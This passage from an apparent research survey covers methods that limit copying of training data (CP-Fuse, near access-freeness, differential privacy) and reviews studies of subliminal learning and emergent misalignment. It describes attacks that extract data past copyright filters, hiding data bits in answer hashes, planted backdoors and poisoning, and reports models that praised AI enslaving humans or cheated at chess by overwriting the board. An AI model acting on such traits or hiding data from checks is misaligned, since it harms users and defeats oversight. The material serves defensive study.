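CP-Fuse reduced approximate copying more fully on stories than on Python code. On the stories, every measure of similarity fell to the level of a model that had never seen them. On the code, BLEU, which scores shared short word sequences from 0 to 1, was 0.37 to 0.39 for CP-Fuse, against 0.10 to 0.12 for models trained on the other set. Two plagiarism detectors gave different results. JPlag scored CP-Fuse's code at 0.03 out of 1, which Abad and colleagues describe as close to no plagiarism. Dolos scored it at about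 0.70, well below CP-Δ's 1.00 but well above the 0.35 to 0.40 for code from the other set's models. CP-Fuse seems to break up long runs of copied code but keep a fair amount of the memorized programs' structure.

Combining the models with CP-Fuse did not lower output quality. CP-Fuse solved 47% of the problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, while the two overfitted models solved 42% and 43%. It scored about the same as they did on two other code benchmarks, and its stories got the same fluency score as theirs, a low 2.17 out of 5. MemFree, a filter that blocks any ten-token sequence from the training data, solved only 32% of the APPS problems because it often broke the code by forcing a different variable name or a typo.

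Abad and colleagues also tried to extract stories by supplying longer and longer openings. The passages copied verbatim stayed about as short as before, but BLEU rose slightly.

### Three models, and shards that overlap

To combine three models, Abad and colleagues solve the problem for each pair at every token and use the pair with the smallest loss, meaning the one whose combination stays closest to both members. On Python code, the longest runs were 65, 60 and 42 characters for the three sets. Combining only the first two models gave 70, 68 and 30 characters. Adding the third model therefore gave slightly better results on the first two sets but a worse result on the third, which neither of the first two models had trained on.

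Abad and colleagues put exact duplicates of some protected stories in both sets to test the effect of overlap. The longest runs grew from 26 characters with no overlap to 30 at 10% overlap, 48 at 33%, and 748 at 66%. The jump at 66% is expected, since the rule can't block a story that both models have memorized. The small increase at 33% is harder to understand. A third of the stories were in both sets, far more than the worst 5% that the measure averages over, and Abad and colleagues don't explain why so few of them were reproduced.

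### Later tests

The original CP-Fuse experiments used fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models and no real copyrighted books. He et al. have since compared CP-Fuse with their own method on 16 copyrighted novels. With all six pairs of models they tried, CP-Fuse closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the large model and the safe one. But at those settings, only 18% to 37% of the claims in the biographies it generated were correct, compared with 48% to 56% for their method.

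That comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which assumes two models of similar ability trained on separate shards. He et al. instead used their own pairs of a large model and a much weaker safe one. CP-Fuse keeps the output equally probable under both models, so with these pairs it pulls the output toward the weaker model. The test therefore supports the claim that CP-Fuse protects against copying from large models, but it is little evidence of how much quality would drop if the two models were similar in ability.

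*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) groups CP-Fuse with the defenses that have been tested on literal copying but not on paraphrasing.

### A trait that leaves no long run of text

Every copying measure in these experiments compares an output with one particular training text. Abad and colleagues did not test whether a disposition, such as a value, preference, quirk or goal, carried over from one model's data to the combined model.

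The balancing property suggests that CP-Fuse would show an unwanted trait at a level about midway between the two models, because the rule doesn't take into account which model has the trait. In the town budget example, where each recommendation is now a single token, neither model has a lead at the start of an answer. CP-Fuse therefore recommends parks about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for model A and 30% for model B. If it picks parks, A gains a lead of 0.74 bits. This is above the threshold, which is only 0.12 bits here, so CP-Fuse uses only B's distribution for the next choice. If it picks roads, B gains the lead and CP-Fuse uses only A's distribution. Over a long answer with many such choices, the average stays near 40%.

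The lead also resets to zero with each new prompt, so a disposition that shows only once per answer never builds up a lead.

Greedy decoding, which Abad and colleagues used for their main experiments, could make this worse. At 40%, parks is still the most probable recommendation, so the combined model would recommend parks every time, whereas B alone would always have recommended roads.

The three-model variant could do better, because it works a little like a majority vote. If only A has the lean and the other two models otherwise agree closely, those two will be the pair with the smallest loss, and the combined model won't have A's lean. If two of the three have the lean, they may well be the closest pair, in which case the combined model keeps it in full. But separately trained models differ in many small ways, so a mild lean probably wouldn't decide which pair the software picks.

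### What the extra models cost

Splitting a dataset doesn't necessarily increase the computation needed for fine-tuning, because each model trains on only part of it. Abad and colleagues took seven to nine hours to fine-tune each model for 50 epochs. To avoid a loss of skill, however, they recommend giving every model all the data that raise no copyright concern and dividing only the sensitive part. Each model then trains on the shared data, so the total computation grows with the number of models. Sharing data also makes it harder to remove dispositions, because a developer can often tell which data are copyrighted but may not notice a trait in data that look harmless. Sharing those data puts the trait into every model.

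CP-Fuse runs each model once per token. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations per token, so two need about 28 billion, and storing both takes twice the memory. The delay can be small if the models run in parallel. Abad et al. measured 15.8 tokens per second for CP-Fuse with two models on one graphics processor, compared with 16.3 for a single model. Calculating how much weight to give each model took less than a thousandth of a second per token. He et al. found a slowdown of 1.3 times with a 70-billion-parameter model and a small partner. A developer could avoid running multiple models by training a single model on the combination's outputs.

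The drop in performance from giving each model less data may matter more. FlexOlmo provides the best evidence on this at a larger scale. Shi and colleagues started from a public 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, and continued training a separate copy on each of seven sources, such as news, code, math and Reddit, for 50 billion tokens each. The public model averaged 42.4 points over 31 tasks. All seven specialized copies averaged less, from 29.5 to 41.8, because each improved in its own field but got worse elsewhere.

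FlexOlmo, which joins separately trained modules for these sources into one model with 37 billion parameters, averaged 52.4. So independent training on separate sources can produce a strong combined model. But a smaller version with four modules scored 47.8, lower than the 51.5 scored by a model trained jointly on all the same data with about twice the computation.

But FlexOlmo doesn't require its modules to agree. At each layer, a router selects the four modules that best suit the current token. This let FlexOlmo keep most of the math specialist's skill. It scored 48.5 on math tests, where the specialist scored 53.1 and no other single-source model scored above 13.6. Requiring agreement would probably have suppressed much of that skill, since only one source taught it. But the router can also let a source's disposition reach the output, especially on the topics that source knows best. Even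 memorized text still gets through at a low rate. Shi and colleagues could extract 0.7% of the math documents they tried from FlexOlmo, compared with 1.6% from the math specialist and 0.1% from the public model, which wasn't trained on them.

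## The clean-room critique: copying across many prompts

Near access-freeness compares a model with a safe model on one prompt at a time. Cohen constructs two models that satisfy the definition and still reproduce their training data word for word. One outputs a whole work in response to a single prompt that describes the work without quoting it. The other reveals a few bits of the data in each answer, which a user can piece together over many prompts. Both models are artificial, but a guarantee has to hold for every model that meets the definition, so the examples show that meeting it does not rule out verbatim copying.

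### A prompt that contains only ideas

Since copyright doesn't cover ideas, a user who describes a book's theme to a model has copied nothing. Cohen, building on an observation by Thomas Steinke, designs a training method that makes such a description work like a password:

1. The developer trains an ordinary model on the data.
2. The developer also builds a lookup table that lists every work in the data under a description of its ideas.
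3. If a prompt matches a description in the table, the new model returns the work listed there. Otherwise it answers as the ordinary model would.

Now the developer splits the data into two shards, trains a model on each by this method, and combines them with the minimum rule. Suppose a children's book is only in the first shard and a user enters its description. Model 1 gives the book a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of 0. Model 2 has no entry for the description, so it answers like an ordinary model and gives the book's exact text a tiny probability, say 1 in 10 quadrillion. The smaller of the two probabilities is 1 in 10 quadrillion for the book and 0 for everything else. Rescaling gives the book a probability of 1, so the combined model outputs it every time.

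This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because k can vary with the prompt. The two models overlap by only 1 in 10 quadrillion on this prompt, so k is about 53 bits. The event bound is the safe model's tiny probability multiplied by 2⁵³, which is about 1, so it places no useful limit on the event's probability.

A fixed limit on k would prevent this failure. Every draw would be the book, and CP-k would discard them all because it discards any answer whose log ratio is above a threshold. Cohen notes that this version may never finish, but a developer could make it stop and return no answer.

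Real models are unlikely to fail this way on whole answers. Suppose model 1 recites a passage 95% of the time and otherwise gives ordinary answers that model 2 also finds likely. The overlap is about 5%, and the combined model recites the passage with a probability of about 1 in 500 trillion. The failure requires much less certainty when the developer combines the models one token at a time. In the earlier example, where the two models give the passage's next token 99.9% and 1%, the minimum for that token is 1%, and the minimums for all other tokens add up to at most 0.1%. After rescaling, the passage's token has a probability of at least 91%, compared with 76% under the geometric rule.

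### A few bits at a time

Cohen's other model keeps k small on every prompt. The safe model here outputs random bits, so it contains no information about any protected work. Suppose k is 10 and the training data is one long string of bits. When the user enters 1, the trained model outputs bits 1 to 10 of the data. When the user enters 11, it outputs bits 11 to 20, and so on. The safe model would produce any particular ten bits with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the trained model is exactly 10 bits away from it, as the definition permits. A user who enters 1, 11, 21 and so on recovers all the training data. At eight bits per character, a novel of 500,000 characters takes 400,000 prompts.

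Even a k far below 1 doesn't prevent this. The model can answer with a single bit that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, such as 53.6% of the time when k is 0.1. If the user repeats the prompt about 1,000 times and takes the majority answer, the result is right about 99% of the time. Cohen proves that a user can recover the entire dataset this way, with a number of prompts that grows only polynomially with the size of the data and with 1/k.

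The random bits only simplify the proof. Cohen remarks that the same trick works with a more realistic safe model if the trained model hides the data in a hash of its answers, a short code computed from their text. The model would write ordinary sentences but slightly favor those whose hash contains the right bit, and no single answer would look suspicious.

Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if one procedure, fixed in advance, can extract protected text from any dataset when given only a work's ideas. A user who follows such a procedure can't be to blame for the copying, since the procedure contains no knowledge of the text. Both constructions are tainted, so Cohen rejects NAF as a definition of provable copyright protection, but concedes that it may give useful protection in many natural settings.

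The arithmetic supports this concession. Repeating a prompt does little harm if the whole passage has to appear in one answer and the prompts don't depend on the protected work. If k is 10 bits and the safe model produces the passage with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, a billion prompts would have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it. The danger is greater when a user can collect the information in small pieces across many answers.

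### The attack on CP-k

In *VA3*, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) attacked the copyright method in practice. They fine-tuned two copies of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, on separate shards. In one shard they repeated a copyrighted image until it made up 1% of the data. They then requested images many times, filtered the results with a version of CP-k, and kept the image most similar to the copyrighted one. Repeated attempts make an unlikely success probable. An attempt that works 1% of the time has a 99% chance of working at least once in 459 attempts.

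On one of Li and colleagues' two datasets, with a filter that let through 5% of the images, a single attempt with the target's original caption produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%. With prompts optimized to get past the filter, the rate was 8.52% for single attempts and 77.36% for repeated ones. Li and colleagues judged infringement by a similarity score, since no accepted measure exists.

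Cohen objects that the attacker already knows the target image and is trying to reproduce it, so the user is to blame for the result. This objection matters less for the experiment itself, because the prompts were only a few words long and contained nothing copyrightable. A more serious objection is that Li and colleagues fixed the share of images that pass the filter, whereas CP-k fixes the threshold. If nearly every image for some prompt is a copy, a fixed threshold can reject them all, but a filter that always accepts the best 5% has to let some copies through. The CP-k theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the version they attacked, and the results don't apply to models with one fixed k for all prompts.

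Cohen still regards the attack as strong evidence of weaknesses in CP-k, and finds the single-attempt rates more important than the repeated-attempt rates because they show that a short prompt with no protected content can get a copy past the filter in one attempt. Cohen suspects much the same cause as with the lookup table, because a model fine-tuned on so many copies generates the image with too high a probability for the filter to catch every case.

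### Objections from copyright law

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, argue that NAF is based on a misunderstanding of the law. If you copied the plaintiff's work, it is no defense that you would have produced the same thing without it. They adapt an example by the judge Learned Hand, who imagined someone composing Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" anew without ever having known it. That person would own a copyright in the new ode, although anyone could still copy Keats's. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann call the second poet Shmeats and point out that someone who copied Shmeats's ode can't escape liability by arguing that they would otherwise have copied Keats's.

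Cohen agrees that a developer whose model trained on a work had access to it, regardless of what a model trained without the work would have done. Any protection NAF offers comes from making similar outputs unlikely, and the comparison with a safe model doesn't excuse those that still occur.

This objection doesn't apply to using the method on dispositions. A developer who wants to remove a vendor's bias needs to know whether the model behaves as it would have without the vendor's data, not whether they have a legal defense.

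Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that both NAF and differential privacy are too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. Both are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model indirectly. For example, Andy Warhol made 16 works from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if the photograph was excluded from its training data.

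Cohen accepts both criticisms but calls the idea that copyright reduces to privacy a straw man. The aim is to find sufficient conditions for preventing copying. A condition that is too strict still does this and can be improved later, unlike one that is too lenient. Cohen's own definition therefore has to deal with indirect copies like Warhol's.

### The clean-room definition

In clean-room design, a company that wants to make a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original does but doesn't let them see the original. Whatever they build is their own work, even if it resembles the original. Cohen applies the same idea to the user of a generative model.

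The clean room for a protected work c is a hypothetical setting in which the developer retrains the model without c and everything derived from it, and the same user does the same things with the new model. A user is β-blameless if, for every such work, the probability of producing something substantially similar to it in its clean room, or to a protected work outside the training data, is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying a protected work when using the real model.

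This definition, unlike NAF, applies to the user's final product. It covers any number of prompts, including prompts based on a work's ideas, and anything the user does with the answers. Cohen proves that, under mild assumptions, a tainted training method can't meet the definition.

### Differential privacy and golden datasets

Differential privacy can provide clean-room protection. It is a property of a training method that uses some randomness. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

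Pr(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where δ is tiny. If ε is 2, adding one record can make any outcome of training at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how strongly each record can change the model in a training step and then adds random noise.

The inequality applies to the model itself, so it also covers everything users later do with the model. Chen and colleagues contrast this with guarantees for single outputs, where many outputs together can reveal private training data.

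Cohen's theorem also requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any protected work. The cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* may be in it, or a parody of the cover, but not both. The number of *Mona Lisa* parodies doesn't matter, because the copyright in the original has expired. Removing a work and its derivatives from a golden dataset means removing at most one item, so differential privacy limits the user's probability of copying that work to e^ε × β + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works behind the data, plus β for all works outside it, gives

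κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

The sum over all works makes this limit weak. With ε at 5 and N at 200,000, and leaving out δ, κ is about 30 million times β. Cohen imagines Stephen King accepting a risk of 1 in a billion for his next novel, and someone writing a wedding toast accepting 1 in 10. By the formula, King needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the toast writer needs about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Cohen gives 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, which are larger than the formula allows. Cohen guesses that a careful user can reach 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the theorem might barely cover the toast but not the novel. Cohen considers the sum too pessimistic, since most protected works have nothing in common with what a given user is writing.

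Making a dataset golden is much harder than removing duplicates, which is already hard. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann mention datasets whose makers believed they had removed the duplicates, until better filters found examples that occurred more than 60,000 times. Licensing the data doesn't solve the problem, because two licensed adaptations can contain the same protected expression. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive. That could be enough for fine-tuning, but Cohen calls it hopeless to build one large enough to train a foundation model from scratch.

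### Small leans over many prompts

A bound on each answer still allows a disposition, because a disposition is a tendency across many answers. In the town budget example, the safe model recommends parks 30% of the time. A combined model that stays within 0.1 bits of it on every prompt can recommend parks up to 32.2% of the time. No user would notice this, and it would take about 6,400 answers to gather ten bits of evidence of the lean. But at that rate, a million conversations would include about 21,500 more recommendations for parks.

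The allowance grows as it does in Cohen's bit-by-bit construction. If each answer may differ by k bits, n answers may differ by a total of n × k bits, so with k = 0.1, a million answers may differ by 100,000 bits. For copying, that total is dangerous only if someone combines the pieces from many answers. A lean doesn't require this to have an effect, because each user gets a slightly biased recommendation.

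### Differential privacy for a whole source

Differential privacy seems to avoid this problem. The set S can contain all the models that lean toward parks, even if detecting the lean takes many prompts. The guarantee then limits the probability that training produces such a model.

The guarantee covers one record, but a source usually contributes many. Golden data do not solve this problem, because every essay by a columnist can carry the same outlook. Removing a source's m records one at a time changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε at each step, and so by a factor of at most e^(mε) in total. The privacy parameter for the whole source is therefore mε, and δ grows as well.

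VaultGemma is a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose training without a given source has a 1% chance of producing a model with a particular disposition. The table shows how high that chance could be with the source included.

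| Sequences from the source | Total ε | Highest chance of the lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 200 | 400 | practically 100% |

For three or more sequences, e^(mε) × 1% is above 100%. The figures come from applying the inequality to models without the lean. Three sequences are about the length of one long magazine article, so the guarantee hardly restricts the influence of even a minor source. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

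The actual protection can be much better than this. The formula mε holds for any differentially private method, and researchers have proved tighter limits for DP-SGD. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each fact appeared. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The formula did not rule out learning them. The noise that blocked these facts would have blocked useful ones just as well.

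A test with *Amulet* (2025), a software library for comparing defenses, is closer to the case of an unwanted behavior. In a model with three billion parameters, DP-SGD with ε at 1 suppressed a planted backdoor, a behavior that a hidden trigger sets off, and lowered accuracy by less than eight points. The protection weakened with more poisoned records, as the group formula predicts. A larger dataset may not dilute such an attack, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) presents evidence that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

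Differential privacy also makes models less capable. Sinha and colleagues found no memorized text in VaultGemma, but judged it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. When Ramesh and colleagues had it write encyclopedia articles on AI topics, 43% of its claims were correct, versus 52% for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

A developer can extend differential privacy's guarantee to a whole source by treating all of its text as one record. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on Enron emails in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Senders averaged 13 emails each, but one had 5,049. One method averages the changes that a sender's emails would make to the model, limits the size of that average and adds noise. Another limits the number of emails used from each sender and adds enough noise to hide their combined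 effect. With a limit of ten emails per sender, the second method raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 19.5 without privacy protection to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1.

Those data came from about 18,000 senders, so the model could learn what they had in common while the noise hid each sender's contribution. A developer who buys data from five vendors has only five sources to hide. If ε is 1 for each vendor, it is 5 for all of them together, and training on all their data can make any outcome at most about 148 times as likely as training on none of it. A skill that the model would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning without their data then has at most a 15% chance of appearing, even if all five vendors' data teach it. Combining shard models imposes no such limit. If all five models have learned the skill, their outputs agree, and the combined model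 can keep it in full.

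## Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment: how a source passes on a trait its text does not show

A model can pick up a disposition from training data even if no reader could find that disposition in the data. The clearest cases come from distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A vendor that generates its data with a language model is in effect selling a teacher's outputs.

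### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher a trait and had it write about something else. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. They told a model in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to love owls.
2. This teacher continued number sequences such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in a strict format.
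4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on the remaining answers.
5. They asked this student about its favorite animal in many different ways.

The student came to prefer owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature*, students based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. Students also picked up traits from computer code and written-out reasoning on math problems.

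Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, and it can also pass on misalignment, meaning a tendency to give harmful answers that the model's developers never wanted. Training on number sequences from a misaligned teacher made the student misaligned, even after they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the teacher's reasoning about math problems had the same effect, although they kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students trained on the output of ordinary teachers did not become misaligned.

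The researchers then searched the data for the traits by reading many examples themselves, asking language models to classify the data, and putting examples into a model's prompt to see if it would pick up the trait. None of these methods worked reliably.

The trait is much easier to see in the student than in the data, but it is still a small effect compared with copying. The rise in owl answers from 12% to 60% is a factor of five, or 2.3 bits, so a CP-k filter with a threshold of 10 bits would not block them.

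### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

A simplified version shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change d. On a given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. To see if this points toward the teacher, take its inner product with d:

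d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The input's topic affects J but not the sign. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, the product contains two different matrices in place of J and Jᵀ and can have either sign.

The experiments mostly fit this. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on traits to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. Traits also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think probably came from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of training. They also trained a small image classifier to imitate a teacher. It learned to recognize handwritten digits even though its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the ten digit classes.

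The theorem gives a direction, not a distance. A student could move toward its teacher by an amount too small for anyone to notice.

Sharded fine-tuning meets the theorem's condition whenever a vendor generates its data with a model related to the developer's base model. The model trained on that vendor's shard may acquire the teacher's trait.

### From insecure code to broad misalignment

A model can also pick up a trait from data whose flaw is visible but narrow. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer was code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. As expected, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested that someone who was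 tired of her husband hire a hitman.

On a set of eight open questions, the finetuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Finetuned GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

The controls suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class.

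One hypothesis for why a model learns so much more than the task is that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behavior, so training that strengthens one of these features for code strengthens it everywhere. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature of this sort. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* adds that models can learn the narrow behavior alone, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient, so training tends to find it.

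A dataset of "evil numbers" connects emergent misalignment to the owl experiments. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it generate about 15,000 number sequences, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mostly to questions formatted like the training examples. The trait was more visible in these data than in those of Cloud and colleagues, because the sequences often contained numbers like 666 and 911.

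A combination rule may limit emergent misalignment more easily than a political lean, because misaligned answers are rare as a group in an ordinary model, even though they share no wording. Suppose a safe model gives such an answer once in a thousand answers and k is 1 bit. The event bound then limits the combined model to at most two in a thousand, compared with 200 in a thousand for the insecure-code GPT-4o. The bound is much weaker for only slightly careless advice, which an ordinary model also gives now and then.

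### Where the signal sits

The signal for a memorized passage is concentrated in one text and its copies, so removing them from the training data prevents the model from memorizing it. Researchers have proposed several explanations of subliminal learning, which differ on whether its signal is similarly concentrated.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes results from Schrodi and colleagues, who give the narrowest account of which tokens pass on the trait. A teacher that loves owls writes mostly the same numbers as one that loves cats would. The two differ at a small set of positions, called divergence tokens. If training skips these tokens, the student doesn't pick up the trait.

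Unlike the tokens of a passage, though, the divergence tokens are scattered across thousands of examples, and each is an ordinary number that means nothing by itself. Finding them also requires some knowledge of the trait, because it involves comparing teachers with different preferences.

Aden-Ali and colleagues proposed a mechanism in which the signal is spread very thin. They worked with preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as the better. Their method writes no new text. It only chooses which existing pairs to keep, using a score that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) restates:

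w = [log p(y⁺ | x, s) − log p(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Here y⁺ is the better answer to prompt x, y⁻ is the worse one, and s is a system prompt that describes the trait. The score is high if adding s makes the model favor the better answer more strongly. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs takes on the trait, even though the pairs are about other things.

The explanation is log-linearity, meaning that the effect of a system prompt on the log-probability of an answer is well approximated by the product of a vector for the prompt and a vector for the answer. The small effects of thousands of unrelated answers can then add up to roughly the change that s would cause. Unlike the numbers in the owl experiment, these selected pairs also affect students built on other base models.

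Blank and colleagues trace the signal to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) to shift its behavior. They computed a vector for each trait by subtracting the teacher's average activations under a neutral system prompt from those under the trait prompt. Fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher wrote gave the student a very similar vector. Adding the student's vector to a copy that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate of the trait, and canceling it in the student removed more than half of the effect. When they removed the vector from the teacher before it wrote its numbers, the student learned almost nothing of the trait.

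This account also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn a preference for those whose steering vector could shift the model's stated favorite. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, steering did not shift the stated favorite and students did not learn the preference.

The trait is concentrated in roughly one direction inside the student, but the training signal that produces it is weak. Blank and colleagues measured the gradient, the direction in which each training step pushes the model, and found only a small component along the steering vector. That component has an effect because it is consistent from example to example while other influences vary. A combination rule can't use the concentration inside the model, since it works only with output probabilities.

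*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* uses this consistency to find a trait nobody has named. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) start with several datasets on different tasks, all written by one teacher, and fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. The teacher's trait makes a small but nearly identical change to every copy's weights, while the changes for skills are large and vary from task to task. They then look for the direction in which the weights change most consistently across the copies. In tests with animal preferences, this method recovered the trait without any labels, and removing that direction suppressed the trait with almost no loss in task performance.

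This is a problem for a rule based on agreement if the developer divides one teacher's data among several shards, because the skills would differ from shard to shard and the trait would be what the models have most in common. The consensus defense of Narang and colleagues depends on only a minority of the datasets carrying the trait. Egan and colleagues also note that this defense keeps the trait from showing but does not stop individual models from learning it.

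### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to fine-tune. It leaves a model's weight matrices W₀ frozen and learns a small addition to each:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, the rank r limits how complex the addition can be, and α sets its strength. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiments on open models at many ranks. The table shows how often a Qwen model mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

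| LoRA rank | Same system prompt as in training | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect peaked at a middle LoRA rank and nearly disappeared without the system prompt used in training, Qwen's default, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. Applying the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while applying it everywhere except that word did not. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to transmit behavior.

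Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences in three models under full fine-tuning. In their experiments, transfer also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent didn't transfer the preferences, because a few very large gradients outweigh the small, consistent one. Adam, the usual choice for language models, avoids this by scaling each weight's changes separately.

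Later results show that the effect can also pass on a tendency to cheat. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess environment in which a model can beat its opponent only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They steered a teacher until it cheated in nearly every game and had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained only on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. The figures are somewhat noisy because each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher tried to cheat in at least 50% of theirs.

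The same team passed on a backdoor from a teacher that answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. After training on number sequences, students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others. Skills transferred as well. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The best steering vector they could find raised accuracy to only 48.8%, so Blank and colleagues' account probably doesn't cover everything that transfers.

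These results don't refute Nief and colleagues, because every student in *Beyond Owls* used LoRA. Most of the students also trained on the teacher's 32 highest next-token probabilities at each position, which contain far more information than the text, so a vendor who sells only text gives a student less to learn from. Text alone was enough to pass on the backdoor, but this took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17%.

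Both sides seem to be right about what they measured. The effect depends heavily on settings, but the settings that produce it are common. LoRA is widespread in commercial fine-tuning services, and a developer who has to fine-tune a separate model for each shard has a good reason to choose it. Full fine-tuning looks like a useful precaution, at least against simple preferences, but relying on it would be unwise because Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results through OpenAI's service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

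A trait can also pass without a teacher's text, or between models that don't share a base. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model acting as a judge can pass on a hidden trait through its scores alone, while the student trains only on its own answers. A developer who uses one judge for every shard would expose all the models to the same trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the effect beyond text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that ordinary-looking answers from one model can give students from other model families a hidden preference. They suspect that general pretraining gives different models many of the same associations. If so, a vendor could pass on a preference without knowing which base model a developer will use.

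### When two quirks agree on a third

A teacher's trait can also raise other traits in the student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured this for sets of 30 traits, such as 30 favorite colors. For a teacher with trait z, they calculated how much the student's log-probability of naming each trait z′ had increased:

SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log( p_after(z′) / p_before(z′) )

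In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), at least one other trait gained more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. In 508 cases (56.4%), a trait from the same group, such as a color of similar hue, gained more. For example, a teacher that favored emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald".

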